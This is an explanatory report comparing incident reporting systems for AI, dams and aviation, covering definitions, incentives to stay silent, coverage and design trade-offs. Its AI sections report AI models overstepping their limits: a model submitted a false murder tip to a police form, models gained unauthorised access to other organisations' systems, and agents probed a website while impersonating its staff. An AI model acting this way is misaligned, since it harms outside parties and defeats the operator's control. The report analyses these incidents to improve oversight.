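# Who Reports to AI Incident Databases, and Why Participation Stalls

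## What incident databases collect and who can report

An incident database is an organised collection of records of incidents, usually defined as events in which a technology or service caused harm or could have caused it. Engineers, regulators and researchers keep these records so that organisations can learn from each other's failures. Aviation authorities, dam engineers and hospitals were doing this long before anyone did it for artificial intelligence. A database is usually supported by a reporting system, which consists of the rules, channels and institutions through which people make, receive and use reports. Both depend on participation, the extent to which the people and organisations that know of incidents report them.

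An AI failure from the summer of 2026 shows how much can depend on one report. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote as an eyewitness in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Nobody noticed what had happened until Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which relays a local television station. Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

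Two days after that notice, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of misbehaviour by its models. It withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request, and said that it had briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Over the following days, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued voluntary guidance. That guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), covers notice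 to affected parties, to government and to the public. The tip would still be regarded as spam if Anthropic had not searched its logs and disclosed what it found.

### Hazards, near misses and harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) orders the things people might report by how close they come to harm. A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to an incident, such as a known flaw. A situation arises when the flawed system meets the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did. In the Philadelphia case, the hazard was a model prone to submitting forms it should have left alone. The situation arose when Anthropic connected that model to live websites. The tip was a near miss because it went to spam. It would have been a harm event if detectives had spent a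 week on it.

NIST, NSA and CISA instead define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. This definition does not require harm to outsiders, and a near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such a breach. If an agent gets past its restrictions but causes no harm, the federal agencies would therefore count an incident, while Wei and Heim would count a near miss. Databases that use different definitions could publish different totals for the same events.

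Near misses matter mainly because they give analysts many more cases to study than major harm does. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% were near misses that caused no harm. Another estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. The hospital percentages cover only the incidents that staff reported. If nurses report harmless slips less often than serious injuries, the true share of near misses is even higher.

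The case for collecting near misses assumes that they share causes with accidents, so that fixing those causes prevents some accidents. Wei and Heim cite work from other industries in support of this. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) applies the same idea to AI and urges organisations to treat near misses as data about the health of a deployed system, rather than as isolated anecdotes from users, as many now do. But if the threshold for reporting is too low, staff receive too many trivial complaints and may miss an important report.

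### Who knows what

Knowledge of an AI incident is often split between parties. For example, the Philadelphia police had the false statement but could not tell that software had written it, while Anthropic had the log but could not see what happened to the tip.

The operator, the company that runs the system, holds records of what the system did. The developer that built the model knows its design and training and can compare failures across many customers, but may see little of how any one customer uses the product. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools as the evidence most likely to explain an incident, and developers and operators hold nearly all of it. Employees know things that logs don't record, such as a warning that a manager dismissed, but few of them see the whole system.

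People outside the company see less of an incident. Users see a bad output but not its cause, and victims feel the effect but may never learn that AI was involved. Some can investigate for themselves. The research group Epoch AI published *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* after agents in an outside evaluation probed its site and impersonated its staff in October 2026. Others find only traces of what happened. The research lab Transluce hosts reports of agent activity on the public internet, and one entry in its *Incident Investigations*, about searches of old newspapers, lists the model and operator as unknown. Regulators can compel companies to hand over records and can compare companies, but only within their legal powers and only once they have heard that something happened. Journalists can reach victims, court files and insiders willing to talk, but they cannot open a company's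 logs and seldom cover an event that hurt nobody.

People also tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A regulator that relies on the public to report problems will therefore hear about few of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours a system open to both developers and users, partly to narrow the gap between what industry and government know.

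### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, dams, rail and healthcare, and summarized the design of a reporting system in seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security |
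| How far the risk has gone | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory by law |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous |
| Action after the report | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

In confidential reporting, the recipient knows the reporter's identity but keeps it secret, while in anonymous reporting only the reporter knows it. In a safety incident, an AI system endangers people or property. In a security incident, outsiders attack the system. Rights incidents cover harms such as discrimination. A single event can be a safety, security and rights incident at once.

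Wei and Heim's framework describes reporting systems well but is a weaker guide to what works. They chose industries that already had robust reporting, so their sample cannot show which features made it robust.

### Learning against accountability

The first row of the table constrains most of the others. Safety learning means preventing a recurrence, while accountability means making those responsible answer for what they did. A designer who cares only about learning wants early, candid reports of near misses as well as disasters, and so will promise confidentiality, rule out punishment and, if possible, have the reports go to a body that cannot fine anyone. A designer who cares only about accountability wants names, a legal duty to report serious harm, and a regulator that receives the reports and can investigate them. Anonymous reports are of little use to that regulator because it cannot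 ask the reporter follow-up questions.

Hoefer observes that a candid incident report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Another developer could use the report to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to prove negligence. A company's lawyers know this, and a cautious lawyer will remove the details that engineers elsewhere most need.

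Wei and Heim find that systems built for both goals are rare, and suggest running separate systems side by side. Other measures can reduce the conflict within a single system. Before sharing reports, the recipient can de-identify them by removing names and other identifying details. Lawmakers can create a safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties for those who report under stated conditions, or extend legal privilege, which keeps a document from being demanded or used as evidence in court. Each of these measures makes it harder for people who were harmed to get redress.

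Accountability can also improve safety. A 2023 study of American data-breach laws, which Wei and Heim cite, found that compulsory reporting to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms that expected exposure took more care. If so, the laws prevented harm through fear of consequences rather than through shared lessons. The study also found that where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, firms treated the exemption as covering thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key, and did not report them.

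### Why staying silent pays

Even with no lawsuit in prospect, the reporter bears the reputational damage, legal exposure and loss of secrecy, while everyone who reads the report benefits. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does best by holding back, but all end up worse off than if all had contributed.

Suppose companies A and B have each had one failure that the other doesn't know about. A company loses 3 units by publishing a report and gains 5 by reading the other's report, because it can then avoid the same failure.

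| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If company B reports, company A gets 5 by staying silent and 2 by reporting. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −3 by reporting. Either way, A is better off by 3 if it stays silent. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and get nothing, when each could have had 2. The loss grows with the number of companies. With ten, one report would give the other nine a total of 45, but the reporter would still lose 3.

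In this example, confidentiality might reduce A's loss from reporting from 3 to 1, but it wouldn't eliminate the loss. A needs a benefit available only to those who report, or a penalty for staying silent. American pilots who report their own mistakes get such a benefit, a limited immunity from penalties. A legal duty to report creates a sufficient penalty if the expected fine exceeds 3. A third option is to let only contributors read the reports. A then gains 2 by reporting if B also reports, so both may keep reporting. But both may also stay silent, because the first to report loses 3 and has no other reports to read.

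Real companies may be rivals, in which case A loses more than 3 if its report helps B win customers. Wei and Heim suspect that competition will make voluntary reporting harder in AI than it was in aviation. But companies also deal with each other year after year and can shut out those that never contribute. Secrets also leak, and if A would lose 10 from later exposure but only 3 from reporting, it does better to report whenever the chance of exposure is above 30%.

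When an Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, the company was unlikely to be found out, because the police had no reason to look twice at a spam entry. Anthropic reported the incident anyway, saying that it thought openness about its models' behaviour was important. The police immediately criticised the company for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The criticism was fair, but another company might consider the risk of similar criticism when deciding whether to report.

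Individuals make the same calculation with more at stake, because an employee who reports risks losing a job or a career. In the studies that Wei and Heim gather, fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason people don't report. This fear persists even in anonymous systems.

### Coverage, and what a count can mean

Coverage is the share of incidents that reach the database. (Wei and Heim use the word for the range of people from whom a system seeks reports.) The number of incidents on file is the number that occurred multiplied by coverage. Usually only the number on file is known, so a rise in it could mean that incidents became more common or that coverage improved. Suppose a database with 10% coverage gains 100 incidents one year and 150 the next. Incidents rose from 1,000 to 1,500 if coverage stayed at 10%, but fell to 750 if coverage doubled to 20%.

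In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of model activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth incident among transcripts the search had missed. This raised the count by a third, although the incident had happened in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That result is better evidence of how often such incidents had happened than the first three disclosures, because it comes from a search of known size.

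Few databases have a measure of how thoroughly anyone looked for incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, will grow when AI fails more often, but also when editors become more interested in AI. Coverage can also differ by type of event, so a database may hold most of the deaths but almost none of the near misses. To measure coverage, researchers have to estimate how many incidents nobody filed, for instance by checking how far two independent lists overlap. Aviation has such an estimate for one narrow category, wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of these collisions reach the US regulator's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one central channel, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total.

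## Dams: a university archive and a database kept by state officials

The United States has more than 91,000 dams that are large or dangerous enough for its national inventory. No single agency regulates them all, and states oversee about 70%. An engineer in Ohio can learn from a failure in Georgia only if someone has recorded it and shared the record. Two organisations have tried to collect such records nationwide: the National Performance of Dams Program, an archive at Stanford University, and the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO), the professional body of the state regulators.

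The university archive and the state officials' database both had predecessors. McCann and Patel (2024), in *Learning from Experience*, trace American catalogues of dam failures back to 1953. A typical entry gave the type of dam, a keyword for the cause and whether the dam breached, so other engineers could learn little from it about how the failure unfolded.

### The Stanford archive

The Stanford programme began in 1994 with funding and practical help from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It was meant to collect and share evidence of how dams perform in service, so that engineers could design and run them better and officials could make better policy. In 1996 Congress created the National Dam Safety Program, which FEMA runs, and the law's implementation plan made the archive part of that programme.

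In a 1998 account in Water Power Magazine, the programme's staff described a cool reception. Engineers asked what counted as an incident, how much work a report would take and what the programme could do for them. Stanford could not compel anyone to report, so staff had to win over professional bodies and federal agencies one at a time. To limit the work, they let engineers send copies of existing photographs, inspection reports and instrument readings instead of filling in forms. By 1998 the archive held more than 6,000 documents. Staff wanted every incident reported as it happened, and said that many states and federal agencies were already reporting regularly, but gave no figures.

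The programme defined an incident far more broadly than most databases do, as an event "of engineering interest" that reveals something about a dam's soundness or operation. An earthquake that leaves a dam undamaged therefore counts. The staff included such cases because a surviving dam can still be inspected, while a failure often destroys the evidence of its cause.

The engineer who held the information decided how to handle legal trouble. If an owner faced a lawsuit or considered the facts commercially sensitive, the engineer could delay the report or never send it. This probably made cooperation easier, but it also let the most disputed failures stay out of the archive.

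FEMA's *Model State Dam Safety Program* (1998), a guide written by a committee of state officials, recommended that each state's law include a responsibility to report incidents to Stanford. The state would send a one-page notice soon after the event, then a fuller report on the sequence of events, the damage, the dam's design and the costs. Later reports would cover repairs, investigations and any legal proceedings. States did not have to follow the recommendation. The Stanford programme has since become less prominent in the guidance. FEMA's *Model State Dam Safety Program Manual* (2022) has an appendix on dam security but none on the Stanford programme.

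### The directory, the failure dataset and the notices

Wei and Heim cite Stanford's Dams Directory as an incident database supported by both industry and government. They say that its material comes from federal programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private collections. This appears to be a mistake, because the National Performance of Dams Program's *NPDP Dams Database* describes the directory as a database of dams. Staff compiled it from existing inventories, including the American one and the world register of the International Commission on Large Dams, and they thank dam owners among those who maintain the underlying data. The contributors whom Wei and Heim list probably supplied the archive of documents.

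The error weakens their argument, because they cite the directory as an example of the support that AI incident databases lack. Support for a list of dams is poor evidence that owners will report their failures, since an owner admits nothing by having a dam on the list.

The National Performance of Dams Program's *Dam Failures in the U.S.* reports 1,645 failures between 1848 and 2017, or nearly ten a year. Only 99 were at dams of 15 metres or more. The programme counts a failure only if the reservoir's water escapes uncontrolled, so its failure dataset omits damaged dams that held, even those that nearly failed.

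Fewer than 4% of the failures killed anyone. The National Performance of Dams Program's *Life Safety Consequences of Dam Failures in the U.S.* reports 63 fatal failures since 1850, but excludes dams that hold mining waste, for which the programme has no complete list. The count therefore omits one of the disasters that led to federal action, the 1972 failure of a mining-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia. That failure killed 125 people, according to *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (Normand, 2023), a report for Congress.

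The published summary probably stops in 2017 because nobody has updated it. *Federal Assistance for Nonfederal Dam Safety* (Normand, Horn and colleagues, 2023) dates the accompanying report to September 2018, when 2017 was the last complete year. The National Performance of Dams Program lists only version 1 of that report for download, and its page on the dataset does not explain the cut-off. The programme continued, and its director, Martin McCann, presented new work on incident records in 2024. But the summary omits everything after 2017, including the failure of two Michigan dams in May 2020, which forced about 10,000 people to evacuate.

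Wei and Heim also mention a separate Stanford database of incident notices, which engineers are meant to submit in real time. The one-page notice in FEMA's 1998 guide was designed for this kind of reporting. It is unclear how many states still send notices.

### The state officials' database

ASDSO began its own collection in 2010 with the Department of Homeland Security. It started with a small number of older failure records, then asked state programmes for both failures and lesser incidents. Most records arrive the year after the event, when ASDSO makes its annual request for data on each state's performance, and that is often when it first hears of an incident.

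ASDSO warns on its page *Search the Dam Incident Database* that the collection is not comprehensive, that its information from federal agencies is incomplete and that some entries may be wrong. In November 2026 the page still gave January 6, 2025 as the date of the last update, so the database had almost nothing on the previous 22 months and probably lacked some incidents from 2024 as well.

The best entries show why near misses are worth collecting. One in ASDSO's *Dam Incident Database Search* describes Adobe Creek, a Colorado dam completed in 1904. In March 2016, water began seeping along an outlet pipe and opened new cavities. The owner activated the emergency plan and brought in an engineer and a contractor, who made emergency repairs, and the dam held. Another engineer could learn from the entry what the warning sign was and how the owner responded.

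Other entries give much less detail. Two Texas records, dated 1960 and 1970, have a one-word description, "piping", the engineers' term for water eroding a channel through a dam. A Missouri record lists a slide about 30 feet wide on the face of a dam as a failure, without mentioning any escape of water. Stanford would count that as a failure only if the reservoir had escaped.

### How much the records miss

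ASDSO acknowledges on its website that nobody knows exactly how many American dams have failed. The site gives state-reported totals for 2005 to 2013, and Normand gives totals from the same kind of source for 2000 to 2020. *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (Dupuis, de Melo and Rix, 2023) uses the American entries in a worldwide database of dam failures.

| Count | Period | Failures | Other incidents |
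|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford dataset | 1848–2017 | 1,645 | Not included |
| Dupuis and colleagues | From 1848 | 2,543 | Not counted separately |
| ASDSO | January 2005–June 2013 | 173 | 587 |
| Normand | 2000–2020 | 270 | 581 |

The first two rows differ by almost 900 failures. Some of the difference may come from later years or a looser definition, so it does not measure Stanford's coverage. The last two rows are harder to reconcile because the shorter period has more incidents than the longer period that contains it. Someone must have changed the definition or the records between the two counts. Normand warns that the figures are uncertain, that few private or local dams are included because reporting is voluntary, and that "other incidents" can include drownings unrelated to any defect in a dam.

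Normand's figures contain only about two other incidents for every failure. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, near misses outnumbered harmful incidents by more than four to one. The ratio for dams is lower, probably because state officials seldom hear about the smaller events, though dams may be different. Gee, Young and colleagues (2024) say in *Dam Safety Incident Reporting and Tracking* that engineers have historically reported only major failures and near failures.

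Uneven collection can also create a false trend. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) relays a warning from the conservation group American Rivers, based on ASDSO data, that failures and emergency interventions rose from an average of 3 a year in 1994–2003 to 76 a year in 2014–2023. But ASDSO did not start asking states for incidents until 2010, after the first period had ended. The figure of 3 is also hard to believe because Stanford's long-run average is nearly ten failures a year. Part of the rise is real, since record floods breached more than 100 dams in North and South Carolina between 2015 and 2018, but these figures cannot show how much.

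Dupuis and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared dams by date of construction. Dams built after 1990 appeared to fail more often per year of service than dams built before 1920. They attribute this mainly to better reporting in recent decades and the loss of older records. To correct for lost records, they assumed that every fatal failure was on file and that fatal failures had always made up the same share of the total. They call the second assumption "dubious", and the correction added only 6% to the count of failures.

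### An inventory of what could fail

To calculate a failure rate, Dupuis and colleagues needed to know how many dams existed and for how long. They used the National Inventory of Dams, which lists dams whether or not anything has gone wrong with them. The US Army Corps of Engineers first published it in 1975, after Congress responded to several failures. A dam qualifies if it is at least 25 feet high and stores more than 15 acre-feet of water, or if it is more than 6 feet high and stores at least 50 acre-feet. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Smaller dams qualify if their failure would pose a significant threat to people or property. From this inventory, Dupuis and colleagues estimated roughly one failure for every 2,000 years of dam service, a figure they regard as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

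The inventory also helps with reporting. It lists each dam by name and number, so a regulator can ask about a particular dam and compare the answers from year to year. ASDSO takes much of the identifying information in its incident records from the inventory.

Many entries also include a condition rating, which records a hazard before it leads to an incident. (Dam engineers use "hazard potential" to mean the harm a failure would do, regardless of how likely a failure is.) In January 2023 the inventory included 13,669 nonfederal dams whose failure would probably kill at least one person. According to Normand, 15% of them were in poor or unsatisfactory condition and another 24% had no rating. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found typing errors, inconsistencies and missing fields in the inventory, and noted that dam owners supply most of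 its information.

### Why states report and owners may not

Most state programmes regulate dams that they do not own, as ASDSO explains, so an official who sends in a record is usually reporting someone else's failure. This eases the collective action problem because exposure mainly harms the owner, though it also does the official some harm. After a spillway at Oroville Dam in California crumbled in 2017 and the authorities ordered nearly 200,000 people to evacuate, investigators questioned how thoroughly both the state and the federal regulator had overseen the dam.

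Federal grants give states some reason to take part. FEMA offers them to states that meet, or are working towards, the requirements of the dam safety law, and shares a third of the money equally among participating states. The infrastructure law of 2021 added $148 million for these grants. FEMA uses its model programme to guide improvements to state programmes, and the 1998 version recommended reporting to Stanford. But reporting is still voluntary, so the grants encourage it only weakly. They probably improve coverage more by paying for inspections, which can uncover problems that owners have missed or kept quiet.

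Professional ties help too. The officials send their records to their own association and meet the people who use those records. ASDSO's *FY25 Annual Report* lists more than 3,500 members and over 1,500 attendees at its 2024 conference. Volunteers also completed a book of more than 300 pages on the lessons of past failures.

The rule is firmer for hydropower dams with a federal licence, whose operators must report conditions that affect a dam's safety to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. This does not ensure that the information reaches ASDSO's public database.

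For most other dams, the state depends heavily on the owner to report problems. FEMA's model programme says that owners must immediately tell the state about any condition that threatens a dam, but they have strong reasons to keep quiet about a defect that no inspector has noticed. An owner who reports one may be ordered to repair it. About 65% of American dams are privately owned, and many owners cannot afford the work, according to ASDSO (2025). An owner may also be liable for flooding downstream, and a candid report could become evidence in a lawsuit.

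Security concerns can also limit what officials publish. Information about a dam's weaknesses helps people living below it understand their risk, but it could also help an attacker. The federal government paid more attention to this danger after September 2001, but more recently it has made the inventory more open. Davis (2022) wrote in *Key National Dam Database Gets Major Upgrade* that the Corps had made the inventory considerably more useful to journalists.

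Many dams have no regulator to report to. ASDSO's figures imply that about a quarter of American dams are unregulated, and Alabama has no state programme at all. Texas exempts 3,237 of the 7,384 dams under its jurisdiction, and its programme has 36 staff, according to Lancaster (2025), in *Dam Safety Updates*. That is a large staff by American standards, since only 15 states had more than seven full-time employees working on dam safety in 2021. Congress provided about $3 billion for dams in 2021 but later redirected $364 million of it, according to ASCE (2025).

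The failure of Spencer Dam in Nebraska shows what can happen when a state loses track of a dam's history. On March 14, 2019, river ice jammed the spillway, and water and ice poured over the earth embankment and destroyed it. A man living just downstream died. Ice had already caused the dam to fail in 1935 and had damaged it in 1960 and 1966. In 1966 the operators received a warning of an ice jam upstream and drained the reservoir in time, but in 2019 they received none. McCann and Patel report that the state regulator did not know about the 1935 failure until after the dam failed again. They blame poor record-keeping and inspections done only in warm months, and note that the regulator had fewer staff than many of its counterparts. The regulator had also underestimated the danger to the man downstream and had not required an emergency plan.

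McCann and Patel propose a fuller record that shows how one event led to another. Each event is labeled with a capital letter and each contributing condition with a lowercase one, and a line of text links them. For example, "B | A * r" means that event B followed event A and that condition r contributed. Software can turn the text into a diagram, and engineers could search a large collection for every case with a particular condition, such as ice jamming a gate. Spencer Dam is their only worked example. State staff who now describe an incident in a single word would need much more time, and probably more information from owners, to produce such a record.

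## Aviation: confidential reports from pilots, controllers and crews

Nebraska's dam regulator did not know that Spencer Dam had failed before. American aviation created its best-known reporting system after a crash that also had a little-known precedent. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators then learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain.

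That airline had told its own pilots about the near miss but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. The idea of a national collection of incident data had already come up in 1958, at the hearings on the law that created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates.

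The FAA started its own reporting programme on April 30, 1975. According to Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA soon recognised that people would be reluctant to trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. That August it agreed that NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to penalise pilots or airlines, would receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976.

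According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, NASA runs the system, the FAA pays for it and offers reporters protection from penalties, and people who work in aviation send the reports. Wei and Heim attribute part of the system's success to the FAA involving the industry early in the design. An advisory committee from the aviation community still meets to review how well the system works.

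NASA's independence is limited because the regulator funds ASRS. In 2025 the federal government asked the public to comment on ASRS, and some people feared cuts. Wiles reports that an official of AOPA, a pilots' association, said the association had been told it was a routine review. ASRS was still running in April 2026, when it turned 50.

### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a commentary on SAFE, a proposed exchange of incident findings among AI companies. While flying around California, he clipped the corner of Class B airspace, the zone around a very busy airport that pilots may enter only with a controller's clearance. The controller had told him to remain clear, but another radio call blocked part of the message, and Accascina thought he had been cleared to enter. The mistake did no harm, and he reported it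 to NASA.

A report consists of a written account and an identification strip with the reporter's contact details. Pilots can file online or by post, and organisations can forward copies from their internal reporting systems. NASA stamps each report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell an odd event from a common one.

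The analysts check for crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect, and for dangers that need quick action. They also group reports of the same event into one record. If the controller who spoke to Accascina had also filed a report, NASA could have compared the two accounts.

An analyst may call the reporter to clarify details. In Accascina's case, the analyst might have asked which words he heard and how busy the radio was. NASA then removes information that identifies the reporter or anyone else named in the report. It returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing, keeps no copy of it, and later destroys the original report.

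ASRS reports are therefore confidential while analysts still have questions and anonymous afterwards. Once the strip is gone, a researcher who notices a pattern years later cannot contact the pilots involved. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the scheme's terms, says that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

If a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends a de-identified alert to the organisation responsible, but it cannot order a correction. In 2023 it sent an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. An airport representative replied that the markings met the standards, but staff would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert that year, the FAA found that two of its charts were inconsistent about a holding pattern, the circuit that aircraft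 fly while they wait, and arranged to correct them.

NASA rarely issues such alerts. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or roughly one for every 250 reports. Most reports are useful mainly when analyzed together or as lessons for other crews.

Analysts choose some reports to code in detail and add to a database that anyone can search online. NASA also prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. A pilot at any airline can now read about a near miss like the one United's crew had in 1974.

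### What the reporter gains

The FAA offers reporters two protections. The first is that it will not seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern a crime or an accident. Federal regulations contain this ban. The second applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets four conditions:

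- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to hold the certificate.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in any enforcement action during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

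The returned identification strip proves that the last condition was met. The circular contains no promise about revocation, the outright loss of a certificate. It also lacks the force of law, so the FAA could probably withdraw the waiver more easily than the ban on using reports.

The waiver cancels the penalty, but the violation stays on the pilot's FAA file, according to DOM Magazine's *Changes To The Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities For Mechanics*. Under the third condition, that finding would also make the pilot ineligible for the waiver for the next five years. Pilots can report as many mistakes as they like, but can expect the FAA to waive a penalty only about once every five years.

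People who report crimes or accidents lose their confidentiality as well as the waiver. NASA passes on these reports with the names included. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. One of ASRS's own papers, *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, argues that a voluntary system usually has to exclude crimes and deliberately unsafe acts. ASRS also excludes all accidents, including those caused by an honest mistake.

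The waiver helps a pilot only if the FAA might learn of the violation some other way. Suppose a pilot considers a suspension 100 times as bad as the effort of filling in the form. Filing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the FAA learns of the violation is above 1%. Accascina had reason to think a controller had seen him on radar, so the chance in his case was probably much higher. The waiver gives pilots no reason to report mistakes that nobody else could detect, but they may still do so to help others, and Accascina says he wanted a credible place to tell the truth.

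Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, doubts that the same bargain would work in AI. He argues that controllers can see an aircraft without a report from its pilot, but a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no comparable way to observe them. He also thinks lawmakers would be unwilling to offer those companies immunity. Accascina replied that a common record would still be better than none.

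The bargain also suits aviation because the reporter is usually one person describing one event. NASA removes the names of the other parties too, so a pilot's report does little damage to the airline's reputation. A company that reported a failure of its only product would be much harder to anonymize.

### What the number of reports can and cannot show

The number of reports has grown greatly. NASA gives annual totals up to 2023 and says the total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million by April 2026.

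| Period | Reports in the year | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | – | About 400 |
| 2014 | 90,100 | 7,508 |
| 2019 | 107,879 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 65,656 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 106,087 | 8,841 |
| Early 2026 | – | Generally over 10,000 |

(The last figure is NASA's description of recent intake. February 2026, with 8,846 reports, fell short of it.)

The monthly average was 22 times higher in 2023 than at the start. Reporting became easier when NASA accepted forms online and airlines began to forward reports electronically, so the increase doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights.

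The total also depends on how many people report each event. The waiver protects only the person who files, so two pilots who make a mistake together each have a reason to send a report. Suppose 100 events occur in a month and crews report 20 of them. NASA receives 20 reports if only the captain files each time, and 40 if the first officer files too, even though crews have reported the same 20 of 100 events. NASA can group reports of the same event, but it still cannot tell how many events went unreported.

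The reporters are also unrepresentative of the industry. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and flight attendants 15%. Controllers and mechanics each sent about 3%. Mechanics may send few reports because they make fewer errors, because there are fewer of them, or because they are less willing to report. Incentives probably also skew which events get reported, because a pilot gains more by reporting a violation that a controller might have noticed than a lapse that nobody saw.

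*ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not check whether the accounts are true either. NASA passes information to authorities that can investigate. Analysts also choose which reports go into the public database, so a doubling of runway errors there could reflect a change in pilots' behavior, in reporting habits or in the analysts' priorities.

Reports can be useful even if they don't show how often a problem occurs. A single account is enough to make someone check a chart, and a hundred similar accounts can show how crews come to misread an instruction. Recordings and radar data may show what an aircraft did, but the pilot can explain what they thought the controller said.

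NASA credits ASRS with a part in several changes to flying, including the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. It also says the system was key to developing crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share work. Other research and several accidents also contributed to these changes, so it is hard to say how much ASRS added. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Wei and Heim describe ASRS as the gold standard of voluntary reporting. The 2.3 million reports are good evidence that people trust it, but they don't show what share of incidents it captures.

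### Compulsory reports and programmes run with unions

ASRS leaves accidents to other institutions. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, and a voluntary report to NASA does not replace a required one. Compulsory reporting works fairly well for serious accidents because they are hard to hide, but less well for a misheard instruction, which may leave no evidence outside the cockpit.

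The NTSB then investigates. It has no regulatory power, and it lets outside experts and the parties involved take part. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that this encourages companies to cooperate, partly because they get information about the accident. Investigators can also look for earlier warnings that nobody shared. The NTSB's investigation of the TWA crash revealed United's near miss, which a voluntary system might never have revealed if United's crew had chosen not to report it.

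Many airline employees can also report through an Aviation Safety Action Program, which the airline, the employees' union and the FAA run together. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) lists these programmes and ASRS as sources of information beyond official accident and incident data.

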